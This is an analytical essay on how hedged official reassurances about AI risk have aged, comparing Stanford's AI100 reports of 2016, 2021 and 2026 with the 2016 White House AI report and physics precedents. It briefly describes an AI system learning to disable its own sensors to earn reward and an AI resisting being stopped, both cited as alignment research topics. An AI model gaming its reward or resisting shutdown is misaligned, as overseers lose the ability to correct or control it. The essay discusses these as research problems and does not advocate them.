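# How time-hedged reassurances in official AI risk statements have aged

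## What a time-hedged reassurance says and how it can be judged

A time-hedged reassurance is a statement that a danger is no cause for worry, limited by a word or phrase about time, such as "there is no imminent threat" or "current systems cannot do this". Official writing on artificial intelligence (AI) has contained many of them since 2016, when the panel behind Stanford University's hundred-year study of the field found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Governments, parliaments and AI companies have since used similar words about dangers ranging from cyberattacks to human extinction. Their readers include ministers and legislators, who have to decide whether to fund research, write rules or wait. AI has improved so fast since then that anyone can now compare many of these statements with what happened next.

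Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses a stricter definition, which requires performance equal to or better than a human's on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people across most intellectual tasks. Neither term has a precise boundary. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for both, but once the mist starts to thicken they will disagree about whether they are in the cloud yet. People judging a forecast about AGI may likewise disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

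Bengio and colleagues define loss of control roughly as AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents this alongside the wider definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a company could not reliably switch off one of its own models, that would meet the European definition but might fall well short of the first. So an official who says loss of control is a long way off could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

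### The parts of the statement

A time-hedged reassurance can have four parts, as in this invented example: "Provided that developers keep their models away from control systems, AI is very unlikely to cause a nationwide power cut before 2030." The danger is a nationwide power cut caused by AI. The horizon, or the period the statement covers, runs to 2030. The confidence is "very unlikely". The condition is that developers keep their models away from control systems, and if they don't, a power cut would not prove the statement wrong. Real statements usually lack at least one of these parts, and readers supply their own assumptions instead.

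Even specialists can disagree about how likely a "remote possibility" is. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts a 1939 exchange between the physicists Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi. Rabi asked Fermi whether a nuclear chain reaction, the process behind the atomic bomb, was a serious prospect. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility. Rabi objected that this wasn't remote only after he asked what the phrase meant and Fermi said 10 percent.

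The horizon does the most to determine whether anyone can check a reassurance later, and it comes in three forms.

An *undated hedge* has no end date, as in "Machines that can run a bank without staff are not an imminent danger." Words such as "near future" and "foreseeable" also set no date. The statement looks plainly wrong if such machines appear within months, but it commits the author to very little beyond that, because if they appear in six years the author can reply that six years was never imminent.

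A *dated hedge* is a reassurance with a stated end date, such as "AI will not be able to run a bank without staff before 2032." To judge it, a reader needs only to know the date and have a clear idea of what running a bank involves.

A *present-tense hedge* covers only systems that exist now, as in "Today's models cannot run a bank without staff." It is the easiest kind to get right, because a test can settle it on the day of publication. It also goes out of date the fastest, because it doesn't cover systems released the following month. A reader who takes it as a forecast is misreading it.

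### Five verdicts

When time has passed, a reassurance can end up in one of five positions.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The horizon has ended and the danger did not arrive within it. For a present-tense hedge: the claim was accurate for the systems of its day. |
| Failed | The danger arrived within the horizon. For a present-tense hedge: the claim was already wrong when its author made it. |
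| Still running | The end date lies ahead and the danger has not arrived. |
| Untestable | No observation would settle the matter, usually because the statement has no end date or describes the danger too loosely. |
| Replaced by its author | The same body later published a different judgement, whatever had happened in the meantime. |

Two of these can apply at once. A body may replace a statement that was accurate when it was written, and often should.

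"Held" describes the outcome of a reassurance and is weak evidence about the quality of the judgement behind it. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if there will be no eruption, because experts say that is also credible. Four times in five, the volcano won't erupt and the reassurance to the town will hold, but acting on it will still have been reckless. Conversely, a danger that a careful forecaster puts at 5 percent will sometimes happen.

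### Why "not imminent" can be true and the advice wrong

Official reassurances usually combine a forecast with advice, stated or implied, that nobody needs to do much yet. The forecast alone cannot justify that advice, which also depends on lead time, the time it takes to prepare for a danger once preparation starts.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used an asteroid to make this argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, people would start work on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one can tell in advance how much time a solution needs. The collision was fifty years away when he wrote, so it would have been true to call it "not imminent." Russell was responding to Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, who had likened worry about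 superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell also thought the comparison was wrong, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

Space agencies follow something like this rule. The agencies' joint planning group starts to assess ways of dealing with an object once it is more than 50 metres across and has a greater than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. UN-SPIDER, a United Nations programme on the use of space data in disasters, lists thresholds of 1 percent for issuing a warning and 10 percent for preparations on the ground, with a horizon of 20 years. Because the planners have fixed a size, a probability and a period in advance, they do not need to argue over whether an impact is "imminent".

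But astronomers can calculate an orbit, whereas nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive. Another of Russell's comparisons, retold in TIME, better reflects this uncertainty. An alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive strengthens the case for starting to prepare early. Suppose that preparation takes 15 years, and that the danger has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 15 years and a 50 percent chance of arriving within 25. If work starts now, there is a 20 percent chance that the danger arrives before the work is finished. If work starts in ten years, it finishes in year 25, and that chance rises to 50 percent. In general, the chance of being late is F(w + L), where F(t) is the chance that the danger arrives within t years,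 w is the number of years spent waiting, and L is the number of years preparation takes. When preparation takes a long time, the decision about when to start depends on F(t) for large t, but a statement that the danger is "not imminent" covers only small t.

In this example, an expert could say that the danger was unlikely to arrive within 15 years and have an 80 percent chance of being right. If a minister then shelved the subject for a decade, the chance of preparing too late would rise by 30 percentage points, even though the expert had made no error. The minister would deserve little blame if preparation took only two years, because work could then start 13 years from now with the same 20 percent risk as a 15-year project started today.

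Real forecasts can have this shape. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. By transformative AI he means roughly AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His figures imply about a 90 percent chance that such AI won't arrive within three years, and an even chance that it will arrive within about twelve. "Not imminent" fairly describes the three-year probability but is a poor guide to the twelve-year one.

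### The case for waiting

The arithmetic assumes that a year of work now is worth as much as a year of work later. That is the weakest point in the argument, and Ord himself had attacked it years earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued there that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

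If early work is worth a tenth as much as later work, the ten years of early work in the example count for one year of later work. That leaves 14 years of work, so preparation finishes in year 24, whereas a late start would finish in year 25. If the chance of arrival rises evenly between years 15 and 25, starting early lowers the risk of being late from 50 percent to 47, a drop of three percentage points rather than the 30 it seemed to offer.

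Ord did not apply this discount to work that stays useful whatever form the danger takes, such as training people, raising money, gaining political influence and finding out which problems matter most. He thought some of this work could be worth ten times as much if done early. He added, with less confidence, that some research has to be done in sequence and that extra staff at the last minute cannot make up for lost years. His objection therefore applies more to committing early to a particular solution than to starting early.

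Governments face a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They judge that managing the risk of loss of control could require substantial advance preparation. They don't estimate how many years that would take, and nobody has a well-founded figure. The 15 years in the example is an assumption, and much of the disagreement about whether to start preparing is about that number.

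Helen Toner, in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), recalls the debate over when very advanced AI would arrive, as it stood before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. One side held that it might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparations could take years or decades, so work should begin right away. The other saw no sign of it coming in the next 30 years and thought such work a waste of time. Toner regards both positions as sensible. Both sides could accept the claim that AI was not an imminent threat.

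In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks governments can't simply wait until the date becomes clearer, because the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be left. This is compatible with his 2014 essay, since people may well learn what a technology looks like as it develops, and so aim their work better, without learning when it will reach the threshold that matters.

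### Rutherford and Szilard

In a well-known precedent from physics, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a September 1933 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The full remark, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), is a present-tense hedge, and it was correct. The means at his disposal were machines that fired particles at atoms, and even fast particles scored a direct hit only about once in a million tries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The experimenters put in far more energy than they got out.

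Two days later, a cable report of the speech in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out the qualification about present means. It had Rutherford declaring that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. This may not have been far from his own opinion. According to Badash and colleagues, he believed that the nucleus would remain a sink of energy and never become a reservoir.

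Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read the press reports and took them as a challenge. That autumn he realised that if an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, the process could sustain a chain reaction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study Katja Grace did for the institute, records that he secretly patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. The patent did not keep the technology secret or bring it to the military's attention. Szilard did persuade other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined and published, which set off weapons programmes in several countries. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee that does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project. The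 reactions in the patent would not have worked, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Szilard's early start prepared him to grasp that discovery at once, but much of his specific work was misdirected, largely as Ord's objection would predict.

Badash and colleagues found that even in 1939, when fission was already known, nuclear physicists thought its application was too distant to examine closely, and that the next generation would be the one to make a weapon, if anyone did. The United States dropped two atomic bombs six years later.

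People retell this case because the reassurance aged so badly, but the same history contains correct dismissals that they rarely quote. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston considered whether an experiment might detonate all the water on Earth, and judged the chance "too remote to be considered seriously". He was right, as were those who doubted in 1900 that radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Estimating how often expert dismissals fail would require counting the forgotten ones too.

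## Stanford's hundred-year study in 2016, 2021 and 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University programme that convenes an expert panel every five years to assess the state of the field. The panels reported in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. Few other bodies have had to revisit their own reassurances on a fixed timetable.

AI100 traces its origin to a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, the association's president at the time, assembled AI researchers and scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. They split into groups to discuss near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns, then met for three days at Asilomar in California, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*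 (2021). Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, summarised the discussions in August 2009. The group was sceptical on the whole about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would rapidly design ever more capable machines, but it favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

Horvitz found the questions too large for a single study and proposed studying them over a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014. Peter Stone, who led the first AI100 panel, and Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs the committee that oversees AI100, had both taken part in the Asilomar study. The scepticism of 2009 and the reassurances of 2016 are therefore not fully independent.

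### Three reassurances from 2016

Stone's panel had 17 members, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. AI100 recruits people who build AI systems or study their effects for a living, and it presents the result as an "insider's" perspective. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel's report, looked about fifteen years ahead at a typical North American city. It covered transport, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, employment, home robots and entertainment, but left out military uses. The long-term control of AI was not among these subjects, so the panel's reassurance about threats to humankind fell outside what it had set out to study.

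The best-known reassurance is in the opening summary, where the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The hedge has no date, but it held on any ordinary reading of "imminent", since AI did not threaten humanity's survival in 2017 or 2018. It does not cover anything beyond the first few years.

The panel could easily have set a date for its reassurance, because its whole report used 2030 as a horizon, including for self-driving vehicles, teaching software and police surveillance. If it had written that AI would not threaten humankind before the end of 2030, that statement would still have four years to run. The members would also have had to decide whether they believed it, which is harder than deciding whether a threat is imminent.

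The panel also wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to do so in the near future. The first claim was only about the present, and it was accurate in 2016. The second can't be tested because the panel didn't define "self-sustaining" or "near future". Companies now sell AI agents that work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision, but the user normally supplies the goal, and the agent stops when the task is over. A defender of the forecast can say that these agents aren't self-sustaining, or that they are but appeared after the "near future" of 2016 had ended.

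The third reassurance is the boldest. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) begins by dismissing the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fictional. The panel then contrasted films with reality, where it saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". "On the horizon" is another undated hedge, but "probably even possible" has no time limit at all. If superhuman machines cannot exist, nobody needs to estimate when they will arrive or how long preparation would take. The overview gives no argument for this claim, though one this strong needs it.

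How the sentence has aged depends on what "a race of superhuman robots" means. If it means a population of humanoid machines like those in films, nothing since then counts against the sentence. If it also covers superintelligence, which could be software without a body, the second half of the sentence looks much weaker. A few paragraphs later, the panel wrote about cars becoming better drivers than humans, and it did not explain why machines could surpass people at driving but probably not in general.

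Stuart Russell took the sentence in the wider sense. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that he knew of no earlier occasion when serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also complained that the panel gave no evidence. Russell's version is somewhat stronger than the original, because the panel included the word "probably" and was writing about robots. But few legislators would have drawn that distinction either, and the sentence was on the first page of the overview, where they were most likely to see it.

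Films were also an easy opponent. Russell's asteroid argument needs neither robots nor an early date.

The panel warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so hold back work on making it safe and reliable. This is a real argument against alarm, and it does not depend on any forecast. But it is about how people react to warnings, and it gives no reason to think that quietly starting long-term safety research would do harm.

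The same panel thought that AI might in the longer term become a radically new way of creating wealth, in which everyone should have a share. Although it expected AI in the near term to replace tasks more often than whole jobs, it judged that it was "not too soon for social debate" about how to divide the proceeds. The panel therefore accepted that people could usefully start discussing an economic change decades ahead, but it did not apply this reasoning to a distant danger.

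AI100 later recorded that the report had received wide press coverage and influenced government advisory boards and workshops in several countries. The White House published its own report on AI a month after AI100's came out.

### What the 2021 panel corrected

The second panel, under Michael Littman of Brown University, also had 17 members. Only one, the roboticist Julie Shah, had served in 2016. She led an exercise in which the new panel went through the old report and commented on particular words and phrases, which it listed by page in an appendix.

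None of the comments concerns any of the three reassurances. On the page with the first two, the panel commented on five other phrases. One of these, "potentially profound positive impacts", comes from the next sentence, and the panel's comment on it begins "We remain similarly optimistic" before turning to worries about inequality and discrimination. Near the "superhuman robots" sentence, the panel commented on the sentence just before it, about AI improving health and safety, and on a remark shortly after it about how heavily technology companies were spending.

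AI100's annotators came closest to the subject in a note on the word "compatible", which reminded them of Russell's book. They said Russell was concerned with alignment, or how to build powerful AI whose objectives are consistent with human values, whereas the 2016 panel had probably meant the everyday task of getting AI to work with people. They suggested that keeping powerful AI under human control might begin with thinking of AI as augmenting human intelligence instead of replacing it. The 2021 panel therefore took the problem seriously enough to propose a starting point, but did not connect it to what the 2016 panel had written about imminent threats.

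The new members may not have commented on the old reassurances because they agreed with them or thought them too vague to be worth correcting. They may also have cared more about other things, since most of their comments concern harms that people were already suffering. Their silence doesn't show that the panel endorsed the reassurances, but a reader who used the annotations to find out what had changed since 2016 would have found no reason to doubt them.

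Elsewhere the annotators corrected the 2016 panel. Where the panel had written about preventing certain developments in entertainment and media, they commented, "Arguably, they emerged." They wrote that many harms the panel had treated as possibilities were no longer hypothetical. They were also less comfortable with the panel's advice that society should approach AI with an open mind. They thought a habit of building first and checking later had led people to deploy technology that hurt vulnerable groups and was hard to withdraw.

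Their clearest corrections were about self-driving cars, where the first panel had made the opposite mistake. In 2016 it wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and would probably be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body. It also said that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. The report included a prediction that self-driving cars would be widely used by 2020, a date the 2021 report called "overly optimistic, in retrospect".

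The annotators gave some of the reasons. In one American city that tried a self-driving shuttle, attendants often had to take over, especially for left turns across traffic, and drizzle could leave the vehicle unable to sense its surroundings. Simpler aids had spread quickly. Blind-spot detection was available in 30 percent of new cars in 2016 and 90 percent in 2021. But the panel no longer expected a sudden change to full autonomy. It expected something more like the gradual switch to flat-screen televisions than the switch to smartphones.

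Brooks, who had sat on the 2016 panel, made his own forecast that driverless taxi services would operate in 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028. Unlike "soon", this gives a date against which the forecast can be checked. It also shows that at least one panel member was noticeably more cautious about timing than the confidently worded report.

The 2016 panel expected too much from self-driving cars, which companies were already testing on public roads, and gave little sign of expecting the general-purpose systems that followed. Because it erred in both directions, complacency about the pace of AI can't be the whole explanation. The report described AI systems as specialised tools, each requiring "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That was a fair description of AI in 2016 but a poor guide to 2026, when a single model can write software, translate and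 answer medical questions.

The date made the forecast about cars easy to correct, and the annotators needed only seven words to do it. But they also commented on "soon" and "suddenly", which give no date. A vague forecast may still draw a correction if everyone can see the outcome, as they can with cars on the road and who is driving them. People can't check in the same way whether a threat to humankind is still not imminent.

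### The 2021 panel's own forecasts

The first panel had looked ahead to 2030, but the second wrote mostly about life in 2021. It said this was partly because more people could by then see the effects of AI and wanted to talk about them. AI100 had also given it standing questions, which later panels would answer too so that readers could compare the results. One of them is about "the most pressing dangers of AI". The word "pressing" is a time qualifier, and it draws a panel's attention to harms that have already begun.

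The pressing dangers that Littman's panel described included discrimination, the spread of misinformation and the temptation to treat AI as a cure for every social problem. The 2016 panel had treated these real problems more lightly, and they mattered more than superintelligence to someone who could not get a loan because of a biased algorithm. But an answer about pressing dangers has no obvious place for one that is ten years off and needs ten years of preparation. That danger belongs, if anywhere, under a separate standing question about the prospects for more general AI.

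The panel answered that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". It dropped, without saying so, the suggestion that superhuman machines were probably impossible, and instead described progress on three abilities. AI systems such as transformers (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) could now learn from raw data without human labels. Researchers were training single systems to handle problems from many domains without extensive retraining. They were also looking for ways to let a system apply what it had learned from one task to another. All three abilities turned out to matter a great deal.

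The report was less accurate about what AI still lacked. It said AI systems would probably remain very far from human abilities unless developers tied them more closely to the physical world. This reassurance depended on a condition rather than a date. Over the next five years, models learned mainly from text, images and computer code, and their abilities grew enormously without much contact with the physical world. The forecast can still be defended by pointing to things models do badly, such as physical work. But it would have been a mistake to plan as if robotics had to come first.

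The panel's summary also listed independent mathematical discovery among the challenges that "have remained open". In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The 2021 statement, hedged in the present tense, was correct when it was made but out of date within five years, and readers could not have told from its wording how long it would hold.

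The annotators praised large language models such as GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, as one of the most dramatic advances since 2016. They also thought that the limits of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, were becoming evident. They added, with careful hedging, that the pendulum "may be starting to swing back" towards systems that people design more explicitly. Developers then spent most of the next five years making the same kind of network bigger.

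The 2021 panel was more reassuring about the economy than the 2016 panel. It considered the earlier concern about widespread disruption to the labour market premature, though still worth attention. It wrote that large-scale economic disruption from AI was not yet evident and would "likely take many years, if it happens at all". This undated hedge has held up better than most. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the third panel still could not see AI's economic impact in figures for the whole economy or in what companies were earning from it. The panel concluded that AI was "not yet paying its way". But it also found that investment in data centres and chips was propping up parts of the American economy, so AI was already economically important in another way.

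### The report of November 2026

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired the 12-member third panel. One member, Toby Walsh, had also served in 2021. The report's title, *AI Goes Mainstream*, reflects the main change since 2021. Wooldridge said in a statement that powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The first panel wrote in 2016 that no general-purpose AI existed, and the second agreed in 2021. Wooldridge was not necessarily referring to AGI, which the earlier panels had in mind, but his statement does mean that AI can no longer be described as a set of separately built tools.

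Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces the panel's twelve main findings. In the tenth, the panel wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and added that the older ethical problems had become more urgent too. AI100's first panel had contrasted frightening fiction with reality on the first page of its 2016 overview. The new finding replaces that contrast but stops short of a retraction, because it omits who had once seen the risks as science fiction, a group that included the first panel.

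The finding also names no particular risk, and "emerging" is about as hard to test as "imminent", because a risk can emerge for decades. Other findings are more specific. The panel identified cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI, and as one where powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. It wrote that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". The first panel had excluded military uses from its study, so it made no forecast about them. A reader who took its 2016 report as a guide to the dangers of AI over the next fifteen years would have missed one of the first to arrive.

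None of this makes the 2016 sentence about imminent threats false. Cyberattacks and military targeting can kill people without threatening humankind, and the third panel did not predict in its findings that AI would threaten humankind. But the panel has become less confident in its ability to see ahead. In its last finding, it wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be, even five years earlier, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continued.

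This is a better way to handle the future than "not on the horizon", because it specifies a period and a condition. It also builds the lack of foresight into the advice, since a government cannot safely wait for experts to announce that a danger is near if they failed to anticipate the last five years. The weakness is that "surprise" covers slower progress than expected as well as faster, and the self-driving forecast is a reminder that both happen.

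The panel also warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Neither earlier panel had said this so bluntly about its own findings. As Constantin points out, the warning is one of the twelve main findings, so a busy reader is likely to see it. However, it doesn't indicate which of the other eleven will go out of date first. The finding that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are trustworthy will presumably hold for some time, while a statement about what the best models cannot do might be out of date by the next model release.

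The panel's view of scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power, is the most likely to need correcting in 2031. The panel credited scaling with the main advances since 2021, but wrote that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. It expected the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer. The experts behind the 2021 remark about the pendulum also saw the limits of the leading method and expected the field to turn to something else. The panel may be right this time, but slower scaling would not necessarily mean slower progress, since the panel expected other methods to take over. It did not forecast a slowdown that would give ministers a reason to wait.

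## The White House report of 2016

A month after the first AI100 panel reported, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gave its own view of how far off general AI was and what the government should do in the meantime. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The subcommittee that prepared it had members from across the government, including the Treasury and the Central Intelligence Agency. It cited AI100 and could also draw on five public workshops and 161 written responses to a consultation. The council's Committee on Technology reviewed and agreed with the text. Unlike the AI100 panel, which offered advice to any reader, these officials were setting out what federal policy should be.

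### Three statements about timing

The officials described the arrival of general AI in three places, and the three descriptions do not quite match.

The first reassurance is in the covering letter. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or above that of humans in the next 20 years. This time-hedged reassurance is unusually complete because it specifies an ability, a level of confidence and an end date of October 2036.

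In the main text, the committee endorsed what it called the consensus of "the private-sector expert community", that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". "Decades" has to mean two or more, so the earliest end date is about the same as in the "very unlikely" forecast. But the main text replaces "very unlikely" with an unqualified "will not".

A footnote to that sentence says expert opinion on when general AI will arrive ranges from 2030 to centuries away. Some experts therefore thought it might be only 14 years off, which a reader who skipped the footnote would not have guessed. The footnote cites no survey showing that private-sector experts agreed with one another. Instead, it gives examples of past over-optimism, such as Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade. It took them 40 years.

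Later in its report, the committee cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the covering letter. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 10 percent by 2036, anyone who accepted both figures would have to assign more than 40 percentage points of probability to the following four years. The committee called such predictions highly uncertain, and cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding gave readers equally good reason to distrust an early date for general AI and a 20-year reassurance.

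Still, many experts held the view that the committee described. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, collected some of the consultation responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Sven Koenig, writing for a computing society's AI group, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. These were scholarly societies, though, and the committee did not explain why it attributed the view to private-sector experts. The companies that employed those experts were also the ones a government might one day want to regulate.

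### From a forecast to an instruction

The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Unlike the earlier statements, which were about machines, this one was an instruction to federal agencies. Whether it was sound depended on the lead time, which the committee did not estimate.

The committee also argued that in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on security, privacy and safety problems that were already visible, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It added that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention as a matter of prudence, but should not be the main driver of policy.

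This is a much better argument than "not imminent" because it can hold even if the predicted date is wrong. If the same measures are right whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2130, officials can adopt them without predicting the date. The argument is also consistent with Ord's point that some early work stays useful whatever form a danger takes.

A government needs people who can examine AI systems whether it is worried about biased sentencing software or superintelligence. A week before the White House report appeared, Baum (2016) complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that private salaries were keeping AI experts out of government, leaving it with little capacity to make sensible policy. He thought governments could and should tackle near-term and long-term risks together. The committee recommended bringing in experts through staff exchanges with universities and other organisations.

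MIRI called the White House report "very promising", so at least some of the people most worried about superintelligence did not think it dismissed their concerns.

The two sets of policies could be "almost exactly the same" and the small difference between them could still matter more than everything they shared. A measure that costs c, and is worth b if the fear is justified and nothing otherwise, is worth adopting whenever the probability that the fear is justified exceeds c/b. If a research programme costs $50 million and would prevent $50 billion of harm if the fear is justified, the government should fund it at any probability above one in a thousand. A handful of such measures would be only a tiny part of federal policy, so the two sets would still be almost identical.

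### Measures that only the long-term fear would prompt

Alignment research partly supports the committee's argument. The committee quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded for finding no mess may learn to switch off its own vision, and any company that sells cleaning robots has a commercial reason to solve that problem. In the consultation, Alex Kozak of X, Google's research arm for speculative projects, said the paper's topics were the right ones for making real products safer.

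Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested four research topics, and some of them overlap with that list. But he also proposed work on interruptibility, which means removing any incentive an AI system might have to resist people's attempts to stop it. A firm selling photo-labelling software in 2016 had little reason to pay for such work. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public money for research on aligning AI with its users' values, so that the field could start before serious problems occurred.

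The administration partly agreed with them. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the companion to the main report, has a paragraph on long-term safety and "value-alignment". It says that AI systems might eventually make substantial changes to their own software. It calls for research on systems that check whether they are still following their designers' goals, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, methods for inferring what users value, and values that provably survive self-modification.

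Concerns about privacy or biased sentencing would not have produced that list, so the long-term concern did affect policy in 2016, despite the advice that it should have little impact. The effect was small. The paragraph is a short item under the fourth of seven strategies and includes no funding figure, when the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

Reporting rules for large training runs are a harder case for the committee. It recommended that industry keep the government informed about general progress in AI, including how likely companies were to reach important milestones soon, but companies could ignore this request. Concern about bias or privacy gives the government little reason to turn it into a legal duty based on computing power, because small models can also discriminate or leak personal data. Such a rule makes sense mainly if one expects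 the danger to grow with a model's general ability.

In 2016, though, a reporting rule would have produced little useful information, and officials would have had no good basis for choosing a threshold. Most basic research came from academics and companies that regularly published their findings. The committee's argument was therefore fairly strong about regulation and weaker about research. It was bound to weaken as models improved, and the committee did not give a date or an event that should prompt officials to reconsider.

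Researchers had told the government what might signal that general AI was approaching, and the 2016 White House report grouped their answers into three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot doing the full range of routine housework as well as a person. The second was a single method that covered areas which had previously needed several. The third was progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. The report gave the example of a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation, or write poetry in Russian.

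Today's chatbots do all three of those language tasks, and the same kind of neural network also writes software and interprets images. In 2021, the second AI100 panel already described progress towards both general methods and transfer. The White House committee had asked its subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on milestones such as transfer learning, but the committee did not specify what the White House should do when one was reached.

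### How politicians and the press used the judgement

President Obama discussed AI in an interview that Wired published in October 2016. He gave the interview in August, according to Futurism's *Obama*, so he could not have been repeating the published report. His officials had finished their workshops by then and may well have briefed him, but that is a guess based on the dates.

Obama had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", according to Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016). He wanted them to worry instead about hostile actors breaking into computer systems. This was a sensible ranking of threats for 2016. In another passage, which MIRI quotes, he said it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it came in three or five decades, he added,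 the next generation or the one after would notice it approaching and work out what to do.

The committee had made no such promise. Obama assumed that the warning would be visible and would leave enough time to act. The third AI100 panel found that few people had foreseen even the past five years, which counts against the first assumption, and nobody has good evidence for the second. Most of the people trying to solve the problem ten years later were already adults when he spoke.

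In *White House*, a news story for PCMag, Mlot (2016) described the plans to train federal employees, exchange staff and collect better data, then told readers there was "no pressing need to put these plans into action". Mlot's evidence was the 20-year forecast from the covering letter. But that forecast was about general AI, while the plans were mostly about the AI of 2016, and the committee never suggested that they could wait.

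The White House showed more urgency about jobs. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President followed up with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who would be worse off because of automation. Officials were willing to recommend action on harms that were still partly in the future if they thought those harms were close enough.

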